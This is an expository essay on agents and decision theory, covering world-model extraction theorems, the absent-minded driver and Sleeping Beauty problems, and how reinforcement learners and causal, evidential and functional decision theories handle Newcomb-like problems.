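*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) partly answers this complaint by showing that much simpler choices are enough. The investigator can have the robot choose between trying to make the door open r times in a row and trying to have it stay shut s times in a row. If the door opens with probability 0.3 on each attempt, an optimal robot prefers three failures (0.7³ = 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.7⁴ = 0.240). These two choices show that the probability is between about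 0.276 and 0.318. The robot still has to weigh odds, as a maintenance robot does when deciding whether a difficult repair is likely to work.

Cifuentes also allows agents that choose at random. δ must then be below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two buttons always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

### The experiments

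Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of different maximum depths.

The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600 for agents trained on 500 steps. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031, and was already 0.034 at depth 50. Further questioning probably helped so little because the remaining error was in the agents' own estimates. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them, but the procedure still worked well when their average performance was good.

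However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to answer the questions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test the more surprising claim that the procedure would find a model in a capable agent that wasn't designed to have one.

### Agents that need less, and agents that need more

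Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it must achieve its goals immediately after its first action. For example, if a green button is more likely than a red one to turn on a lamp, an optimal agent with the goal of turning on the lamp presses the green button, whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. It needs to know only which action is better. An investigator therefore cannot use the agent's policy to narrow down the value of any single transition probability, however many immediate goals they test.

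An agent that must cope with changes to the world needs more than transition probabilities. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision in a world of variables that influence one another. Somebody then intervenes on the world, for example by fixing or shifting a variable's value. If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention, then in almost all such worlds its choices determine the complete causal structure of everything that affects its utility. The proof again relies on finding points at which the best decision switches, this time as the mixture of interventions varies. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, its choices determine the causal structure with an error that grows in proportion to the utility it loses.

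The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent in a stable world may need to know how likely rain and wet pavements are to occur together at the next step, but not which causes the other. If someone starts hosing the pavement, though, an agent that believes wet pavements cause rain will expect rain. The 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the variables that determine its utility. This excludes ordinary MDPs, in which actions change the state, so the 2024 theorem is not simply an extension of the 2025 one.

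### From a model one can extract to a model the agent uses

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Suppose an engineer knows all the probabilities in a world of 20 states and 5 actions and uses them to write a table of instructions. The world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and for each one the table lists the right first action for 100 of the counting goals, for a total of 200,000 entries. A device looks up its first action in the table and then moves at random. Cifuentes's proof shows that this is enough for these goals, since a device with unlimited time will eventually return to the right state and take the right action as often as it has to. The device is therefore optimal at every goal the extraction procedure uses, and an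 investigator could recover the full transition function from it.

It would be strange to say that this device knows its world. Its table contains all the information needed to plan a route, but if someone asked it to reach a particular state quickly, it would wander about. The device can't use the probabilities to plan, though the investigator could extract them and do so. It hasn't learned anything either, since the engineer did the learning. The theorem doesn't depend on where the information came from, so "contain" is a better word than "need", which is used in the paper's title in the conference proceedings, *General agents need world models*.

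The information in the table helps guide the device, since a wrong entry would make it fail more often. Tree rings, by contrast, record past rainfall without guiding the tree. But each entry in the table guides the response to only one goal. When people say that somebody knows how often a door sticks, they usually expect that person to be able to use this fact for purposes they weren't prepared for.

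One could reply that the device is competent only at the goals in its table, while the theorem is about agents that are competent at all goals up to a given depth. The number of these goals grows so fast with depth that no table could list them. A real agent with this competence would have to compress its answers, and a transition function combined with a planning method compresses them very well. This seems to be the best argument that general agents use models, but it relies on storage limits, which are not part of the theorem.

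Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses a model. In mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, they look for activity that represents part of the world, such as the positions of pieces in a board game. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. The procedure of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices. It therefore works on systems whose internals are secret, but it cannot distinguish an agent that plans from one that looks up its actions. It can also miss knowledge, because an agent with an excellent model may plan so badly that little of the model can be recovered from its choices.

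The investigator in the theorem can recover the true probabilities only because the agent is competent in the true world. Richens and colleagues point out that one could instead assume the agent does well by the standards of its own model. The same procedure would then recover that model, including its mistakes, which is closer to what philosophers mean by belief. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't also show that the agent must have one.

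In both versions, the investigator supplies the list of states. The goals refer to doors and buttons, so an agent that can follow them must already be able to distinguish doors and buttons. As in the tiger problem, the model covers how an agent gets the probabilities right but not how it comes to divide the world into those states.

### Worlds the agent cannot fully see

The original theorem covers only agents that see the true state. Cifuentes extends it to partial observation and finds, oddly, that the conclusion holds even if all states look the same to the agent. For example, a blindfolded robot can be given the goal of having the door open at most three times in ten, and it may achieve this without noticing. It needs the probability that the door opens to choose its first action well, although after that it can do no better than move at random. It could not have learned this probability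 from its own observations, so it must have got it from elsewhere.

Cifuentes explains that this happens because the goals are about hidden states. If they were about the agent's observations, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing anything about how the world works. The argument also depends on there being no time limit, since moving at random would otherwise be a poor strategy.

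Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the world restarts from time to time, so an investigator can recreate the same history and question the agent repeatedly. They conclude that an agent that is optimal at a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts what it will observe next. This model would be the same for two hidden worlds that always look alike to the agent.

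## The forgetful driver: not knowing where in one's own history one is

An agent in a POMDP may not know which state the world is in, but it never forgets what it has seen and done. Game theorists call this perfect recall. An agent with imperfect recall loses information it once had. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) distinguishes forgetful agents, which don't remember what they decided earlier, from absent-minded ones, which don't remember whether they have decided at all.

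The standard example of absent-mindedness comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), in which a man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this, and he isn't allowed to use any device to keep count.

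### The plan made at the bar

The driver's plan has to treat both exits alike. If he plans to leave at an exit, he leaves at the first one and gets 0. If he plans to drive on, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. No fixed plan gets him home, but a random one might. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

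V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this function is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives slightly less, 1.25.

### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose the driver follows this plan and reaches an exit. Over many trips, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three of every five arrivals at an exit would therefore be at the first, so it seems reasonable for him to have a credence (a degree of belief) of 3/5 that he is there.

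He now reconsiders which p to use from here on. If he is at the first exit, p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. With his credence held at 3/5, the expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So apparently he should leave with a higher probability than he planned. But a driver who always used p = 1/3 would average only 1 per trip, less than 4/3.

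Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because nothing has happened to justify a change of plan. The driver's preferences are the same, and he was already certain at the bar that he would reach an exit. The problem arises even if he cannot randomise. He then plans to drive on, but when he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. But if he is a driver who leaves at exits, he would have left at the first one, so this must be the first exit, and he should drive on.

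But the driver's credence depends on his policy. If he used p = 1/3, three-quarters of the exits he reached would be first exits, and a credence of 3/4 would make p = 1/2 optimal. Only leaving with probability 5/9 is optimal given the credence it produces, and that policy is worth only about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in Leonard Savage's classic version of decision theory, the states of the world don't depend on what the agent does. Being at the second exit does, since the driver gets there only by driving past the first.

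### What the driver controls

The recalculation assumes that if the driver changes his mind now, he also changes what he will do at the next exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny there is any paradox. On their view, he can decide only what to do at the exit where he is. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he doesn't control that choice from here, so he should hold it fixed at 2/3.

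Leaving now is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 1 if he is at the second exit. If he is at the first, he will leave at the next exit with probability 1/3 and otherwise reach the motel, so driving on is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Overall, driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as leaving, so the driver has no reason to abandon his plan of driving on with probability 2/3. This is true only of 2/3, because leaving would be better if he planned to drive on with a higher probability, and driving on would be better if he planned to do so with a lower one.

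Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper already contained this calculation, which they developed with help from Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson. They regard it as one reasonable assumption among several. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

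Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues more radically that a properly formulated decision problem never treats two successive decisions as the same one. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may act first. Piccione and Rubinstein also object to this proposal, replying that the agents could settle into a pattern in which one always leaves and the other always drives on. The one who drives on would come first half the time, giving them an average payoff of 2, which is more than any single absent-minded driver can achieve.

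To test the driver's rationality, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a program that chooses his action at each exit. The driver can then replace it with another program that drives on with a given probability from then on. If the first program drives on with probability 2/3, he calculates that he should replace it with one that drives on with probability 1/3. The only program he would never replace is the one that drives on with probability 4/9.

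This test is probably less damaging than it looks. A driver who is disposed to accept the offer will accept it at the first exit, so he never has to consider it at the second. The credence of 3/5 is right only for a driver who refuses. The logician Joseph Halpern similarly proposed that a driver who reconsiders should assume he is at the first exit. His credence is then 1, and the calculation again gives 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver who draws conclusions from his wish to change the plan should also draw them from his willingness to keep it.

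Even so, they call commitment to the advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The disagreement is about whether a driver who thinks for himself at each exit has a good reason to follow it. A forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why he shouldn't repeat the calculation he made at the bar at every exit and act on the result.

### Taking memory out of a POMDP

The trip is easy to write as a POMDP with two exits, two actions and a single observation, "an exit", but a standard POMDP agent would get home every time. It starts out certain that it is at the first exit. Once it has driven on, Bayes' rule makes it certain that it is at the second, even though the two look identical. Its belief state works as a memory, because it calculates its new beliefs from its old ones and its last action.

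To model the driver, we have to remove the belief state and use a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current observation. The driver observes the same thing at every intersection, so his whole policy is the number p. The best memoryless policy is random and is worth 4/3, whereas the best fixed one is worth 1. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan pointed out in 1994 that a random memoryless policy can beat every fixed one in POMDPs.

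Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) that an agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by John Isbell, prove that randomising at each decision can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded, so ordinary forgetting doesn't create the need either. Randomising lets the driver do different things in two places that he can't tell apart. It helps him much less than memory would, since being able to remember a single exit would raise his payoff from 4/3 to 4.

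This also affects how one interprets random behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers a simpler version of the trip in which only the second exit counts as a success. No random policy is ever uniquely optimal for a task if memory is allowed, but a fair coin toss is uniquely optimal for this task among memoryless policies. An observer could therefore interpret a coin-tossing device as a driver without a memory who is trying to get home.

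Imperfect recall also makes planning harder. With perfect recall, there is a fast method for finding the best advance plan. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, even if the agent can't tell any of its decision points apart, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every large problem.

### Sleeping Beauty

The calculation at the bar doesn't use the driver's credence about which exit he has reached. Whether 3/5 is the right credence is a separate question, which philosophers mostly discuss using a different example.

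In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann and colleagues describe a passenger in a car that leaves at each of two exits with probability 1/2. At the start, the car's probability of leaving at the first exit is 1/2. A passenger who is at an exit, can't tell which one it is, and reasons from frequencies has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first. The probability that the car leaves there then falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Aumann and colleagues conclude that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even without new information.

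The philosopher Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem, from 2000, has the same structure. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers say 1/2, because she knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

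Piccione and Rubinstein had already used a bet on a problem of this form to argue against halving. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she is offered a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. If she is a halfer, she values the bet at 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 and accepts. But she makes the bet once after heads and twice after tails, so she loses an average of $0.45 per experiment.

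The explanation involves both her credence and her use of causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of the present choice and treats her choice on any other day as fixed. Evidential decision theory treats her present choice as evidence that she chooses the same way whenever she is in the same situation. If a halfer reasons evidentially, she expects to lose $2 after tails, so she values the bet at −$0.45 and refuses it. The table also includes a second bet, which pays $3 on heads and again costs $1 on tails.

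| How Beauty values the bet | $1.10 bet | $3 bet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| Thirder, causal | −0.30 | +0.33 |
| Halfer, evidential | −0.45 | +0.50 |
| Halfer, causal | +0.05 | +1.00 |
| Thirder, evidential | −0.97 | −0.33 |

Causal thirders and evidential halfers accept only the bet that is worth taking when judged in advance. Causal halfers accept a bad bet, and evidential thirders refuse a good one.

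Tewolde and colleagues describe both successful pairings for decision problems in general, building on work by the philosopher R. A. Briggs in 2010 and by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022. Their general form of thirding gives each decision point a credence proportional to how often the agent visits it. Their general form of halving rules out histories that never reach the present situation, but otherwise leaves the probability of each complete history as it was at the start. Under both pairings, an agent who follows the best advance plan never sees a reason to deviate.

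The driver who reasons as Aumann and colleagues recommend is a causal thirder. An evidential halfer at the exit assumes that a new p would apply at both exits and gives each complete trip the probability it had at the bar. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and also chooses 2/3. The other two pairings of decision theory and credence fail here too. A causal halfer has a credence of 2/3 in being at the first exit. He values driving on at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he abandons the plan. According to a comment on the forum post, an evidential thirder would choose p ≈ 0.53 because he counts a trip twice if it reaches both exits, although it pays out only once.

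The driver's formula also shows why thirding suits a causal reasoner. For a driver with habit p, driving on at a single exit yields (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. He reaches 1 + p exits per trip on average, and multiplying the two gives 4 − 6p, the slope of V(p) at the bar. Causal reasoning counts the effect of a change at only one exit, and thirding compensates by weighting exits by how often he visits them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this holds generally. An algorithm that improves an advance plan in small uphill steps can therefore find the policies that satisfy a causal thirder. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), which develops algorithms and benchmarks for these problems, uses causal decision theory with a matching rule for beliefs.

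A stable policy isn't always the best one. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent can earn 5 only by choosing left and then right at two points that it can't tell apart. If it always chooses a third option that earns nothing, changing its choice at just one point wouldn't earn the 5, so a causal thirder sees no reason to change, even though choosing left and right with equal probability would earn 1.25 on average.

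### Which credence is right?

Given the payoffs and the driver's lack of memory, the model determines which policy is best without assuming anything about where he should think he is. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) uses this in a model of negotiation where the person receiving the offers is absent-minded. The equilibria are the same if this person commits in advance to a probability of accepting, so the analysis doesn't have to specify what the person believes about the time.

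For the same reason, the model can't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. Each credence leads to the best plan when combined with a suitable decision rule, so good results don't favour either. One could argue for a credence by first defending a decision rule. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, considers games in which the payoffs from separate awakenings add up. In these games, a causal thirder always maximises the payoff expected in advance, while a halfer sometimes doesn't. Conitzer thinks this need not show which credence is correct.

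*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a variant of the experiment in which evidential reasoners, halfers as well as thirders, accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. Some people don't think such losses should decide what to believe. The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends evidential thirders, among others, against objections based on sure losses and double counting.

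Philosophers are still producing arguments that don't rely on betting. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) imagines that Beauty dreams before she wakes. The argument addresses halfers who follow David Lewis in holding that Beauty should become more confident of heads if she learns that it is Monday. These halfers accept principles which imply that her credence in heads is 1/2 while she dreams and falls below 1/2 once she learns that she has been woken today. Two further assumptions about her credences while dreaming imply that it falls to exactly 1/3.

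Others avoid the question. Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends the solutions of the Sleeping Beauty problem to agents that aren't identical, and he defends it as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of rationality. This is enough for someone designing an agent, but it is less satisfying as an account of the driver, who can surely wonder which exit he is looking at.

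### Copies and erased memories

Few people are as forgetful as the driver, but imperfect recall can also describe a group that acts on shared instructions. In 1957, Isbell interpreted a player with imperfect recall as an organisation whose members have the same interests but can't tell one another everything they know.

Tewolde and colleagues give several examples from AI. A driver-assistance system may have to judge how good a human driver is without being allowed to store information about that person. Many instances of one program may run in different places without sharing what they observe. A recommendation system that runs separately on many phones would learn little if every phone recommended the same thing, so its designers may want each phone to choose at random. One instance may also be a simulation used to check whether the program is trustworthy. If the result affects what the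 real instance faces, the environment depends on the agent's policy. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether changing a causal reasoner's self-locating beliefs can lead it to choose the policy that is best in advance in this case too.

Modelling memory erasure requires only a small change to the formalism. The modeller includes the contents of the agent's memory in the state, adds transitions that erase them, and makes the policy depend only on the memory's current contents. The transitions can also insert false memories, and then the agent has to choose a policy that works well even though its memory is sometimes wrong.

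Copying is harder to model because an MDP moves from one state to one next state and collects one stream of rewards. Suppose an agent can either take a certain reward of 0.5 or gamble. With probability 0.1 it wins, and there are then nine copies of it, each with a reward of 1. If it loses, there is one agent with a reward of 0. Before learning the result, each resulting agent is in Beauty's position. A halfer's credence in having won is 0.1, while a thirder's is 0.5, because on average there are as many winners as losers.

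The best policy is also unclear this time. If the modeller adds the rewards of all the copies, gambling is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which beats the certain 0.5. If value is the average reward per copy, gambling is worth only 0.1. A modeller who allows copying therefore has to decide whether nine satisfied copies are better than one. This question doesn't arise in the driver's problem, because each trip has a single payoff, however many exits he passes.

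## Choosing when the environment depends on one's own policy

The forgetful driver has no reason to abandon his best plan when he reaches an exit, provided he takes his choice at the other exit as given. In Newcomb's problem, however, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, the agent seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan as soon as it is time to act.

A person faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a good predictor of such choices put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The person knows all this.

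People who take only the opaque box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000, which is a reason to take one box. But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

### What an ordinary MDP leaves out

There are two ways to model Newcomb's problem as an ordinary MDP, whose transitions and rewards depend only on the state and the action. The modeller's choice between them determines whether it is better to take one box or both. One way is to include the contents of the opaque box in the state. Taking both boxes is then better in every state, but the starting state doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the model leaves out the predictor. The other way is to have only one state and make each action's reward the average amount that people who take that action receive.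 If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, this is $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so taking one box is better.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) accept the one-state model if the predictor forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They think a version in which the environment responds to the policy, whichever action the program takes, is more realistic for AI. A program can choose at random, but someone who has its source code may still know the probabilities it uses.

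A Newcomblike decision process (NDP) is an MDP in which the transition and reward functions also depend on the agent's policy π, so T(s, a, s′) becomes T(s, a, s′, π) and R(s, a) becomes R(s, a, π). Both functions are defined even for actions that π never takes.

Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so comparing the results will probably favour careful driving. But if many self-driving cars are on the road and everyone knows that they are careful, other drivers will cut them off, which makes journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The daily comparison doesn't measure these effects of adopting careful driving as a policy.

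For Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box, and suppose the predictor fills that box with the same probability. To keep the sums simple, suppose first that the agent's choice always matches the prediction. The policy is then worth

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

If instead the agent's random choice is independent of the predictor's, as in an NDP, the opaque box contributes an expected $1,000,000p whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent collects the other $1,000 with probability 1 − p. The expected total happens to be the same, and it rises from $1,000 at p = 0 to $1,000,000 at p = 1, so the best policy is to always take one box.

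For a fixed p, taking one box is worth $1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever p is. A policy is ratifiable if it uses only actions that are best given that one follows that policy, so only p = 0, the policy of always taking both boxes, is ratifiable.

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that passes this test in every state is also optimal, because it satisfies the Bellman equation. In an NDP, the best policy can fail the test, and the Bellman equation no longer identifies it.

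### What a learner of action values ends up doing

Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate the value of each action in each state and usually take the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a program takes only the opaque box 90 per cent of the time. It receives an average of $900,000 when it takes one box and $901,000 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. Both averages then fall, but the $1,000 difference remains. If the program settles on a policy, it will take both boxes almost every time and earn about $1,000.

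Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the program becomes ever more likely to take the action with the highest estimated value, and that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true values under that policy. Any policy it converges to must then be ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. Otherwise another action would be better, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the program would change its policy. The second assumption normally requires the program to keep trying every action. A program that stops exploring could keep taking one box because it would never learn that taking both pays more.

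They also prove that every NDP has a ratifiable policy if its transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy. This condition is often realistic, since an observer who estimates the agent's probabilities from samples of its behaviour will respond gradually to changes in them. Some NDPs have several ratifiable policies. Suppose the agent plays a game against someone who uses the same policy, and each receives a reward of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Always choosing A, always choosing B and choosing A with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but their expected rewards are 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

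Even if a ratifiable policy exists, a program may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen the city where he predicts the man will be. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man stays with probability q and Death goes to Damascus with the same probability, staying is worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing is worth 10q. The policy is worth 20q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 5 at q = 1/2. This is also the only ratifiable policy, because at any other q one city is safer.

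An ε-greedy program takes the action with the highest estimated reward, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. As ε shrinks, the program becomes almost certain to choose one city at each step, so its policy can't converge to an even mixture. It keeps going to Damascus until its estimate for Damascus falls below its estimate for Aleppo, then keeps going to Aleppo until the reverse happens. Even if it visits each city half the time in the long run, its average reward approaches 0 instead of 5 because Death responds to its current policy.

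A softmax program does better here. It gives every action some probability, with higher probabilities for actions with higher estimates, and a higher "temperature" makes the probabilities more equal. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy in this version, and the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps for each rate of cooling, the program reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

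Slow cooling doesn't always make a program settle on a policy. The paper constructs a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but programs near that policy tend to move away from it. It proves that a slow-cooling softmax program almost surely never settles on any policy in this problem. It conjectures the same for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the agent's own probabilities, if a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −10. Simulations support the conjecture, but the paper doesn't prove it.

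### Learners that score whole policies

The failure in Newcomb's problem comes from estimating the values of actions when the reward also depends on the policy. According to Bell and colleagues, most earlier work on learning in such problems used learners that assign values directly to policies, and these learners usually converged to the best policy they considered. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would take one box.

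A recent program also evaluates whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that gives each policy a score equal to its expected reward in the worst environment the agent considers possible. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy is worth

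10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p if 20α − 11 is positive, so taking one box is best when α is above 0.55. The agent made the best choice on both sides of this threshold. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about its environment. The worst-case rule therefore made no difference, and any program that calculated the values of policies would have made the same choices.

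*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. It argues that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its average score can be used to measure self-reflection.

### What the decision theories recommend

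Under evidential decision theory, taking one box counts as evidence that it is full, just as Beauty's bet counted as evidence about her other bets. If the predictor is right with probability r, taking one box is worth 1,000,000r and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r). Taking one box is better whenever r is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. The theory's defenders include Richard Jeffrey, Huw Price and Arif Ahmed.

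Causal decision theory, which Gibbard, Harper, David Lewis and James Joyce have defended, recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is, because the action can't change what is in the opaque box. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Radford Neal, 2026) describes Scott Aaronson's version of the problem, in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the agent's own probability of taking only that box. Evidential decision theory then recommends p = 1, the best policy in the NDP, while causal decision theory recommends p = 0, the ratifiable policy.

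A third group of theories evaluates the rule behind an action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that agents treat their decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. A good predictor's forecast also depends on this function, so agents who follow the theory take one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends the same theory. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, agents do whatever their earlier self would have committed to.

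Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, compares three of these theories on several standard cases. In one, the agent can see that both of Newcomb's boxes contain money. In another, a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking is pleasant and harmless. Kocurek's version of Death in Damascus adds that fleeing means a sleepless night and leaves out randomising.

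| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent and full | both boxes | both boxes | only the million |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | don't smoke | smoke |
| Death in Damascus | no stable answer | stay | stay |

Causal theory gives no stable answer in Damascus because fleeing looks better the more confident the man is that he will stay. Critics of evidential theory think it goes wrong in the smoking case, since not smoking would not remove the lesion.

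### Does the model take a side?

An NDP gives a value to each policy and to each action under a given policy. Bell and colleagues call a policy optimal if it has the highest value, but this definition is not an argument against taking both boxes. A causal theorist can accept all these values and still say that a rational person in front of the boxes takes both. In the model, the theorists disagree exactly about whether to maximise over policies or over actions with the policy held fixed.

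Agents who take one box end up richer, which can make their choice seem right. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes measuring how well a population would do if an outside intervention, such as education, made everyone follow a given theory. Under certain assumptions, his own theory does best on this measure. It tells agents to maximise what they believe their own utility would be if they acted differently. The comparison is clear, but a causal theorist could deny that the results of making everyone follow a theory determine what one person should do.

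The NDP also assumes that an agent with a different policy would have faced a different prediction. This assumption fails for Neal's most realistic predictor, which sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and uses records of what people in each category have done. A student who changed her mind in front of the boxes would still be a philosophy student, so the prediction would be the same. Neal concludes that she should take both boxes.

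Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal argues that causal theory itself then recommends taking one box. On his view, the right choice depends on how the predictor works, but someone writing an NDP has already specified how the rewards depend on the policy.

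### Can an agent choose its policy?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that people facing a decision can choose everything that policy-level theories evaluate. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, so people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, and functional decision theory recommends refusing. But the person has already received the demand, and Schwarz writes that not being blackmailed is "not something you can choose".

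He agrees that an engineer designing an agent should consider how its dispositions affect the situations it will face. But the engineer wouldn't always choose functional decision theory, since somebody might punish agents that follow it. The engineer could also build an agent that follows causal decision theory but has different goals, such as one so proud that it would rather be ruined than pay.

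An NDP describes an engineer's choice of policy π well, since the engineer is outside the model and can compare every possible policy. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that anyone who tries out different agents in a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world doesn't start with that division or know how its rewards would change if the agent were different.

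Functional decision theory asks the agent to suppose that its decision function has a different output. The output of a fixed function is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares have no full account of how to do this. Kocurek replies that the difficulty arises only for agents who are certain which function they use. Few people are certain of this, but a program that can read its own source code might be. An NDP avoids the problem because the modeller specifies the rewards for every policy in advance.

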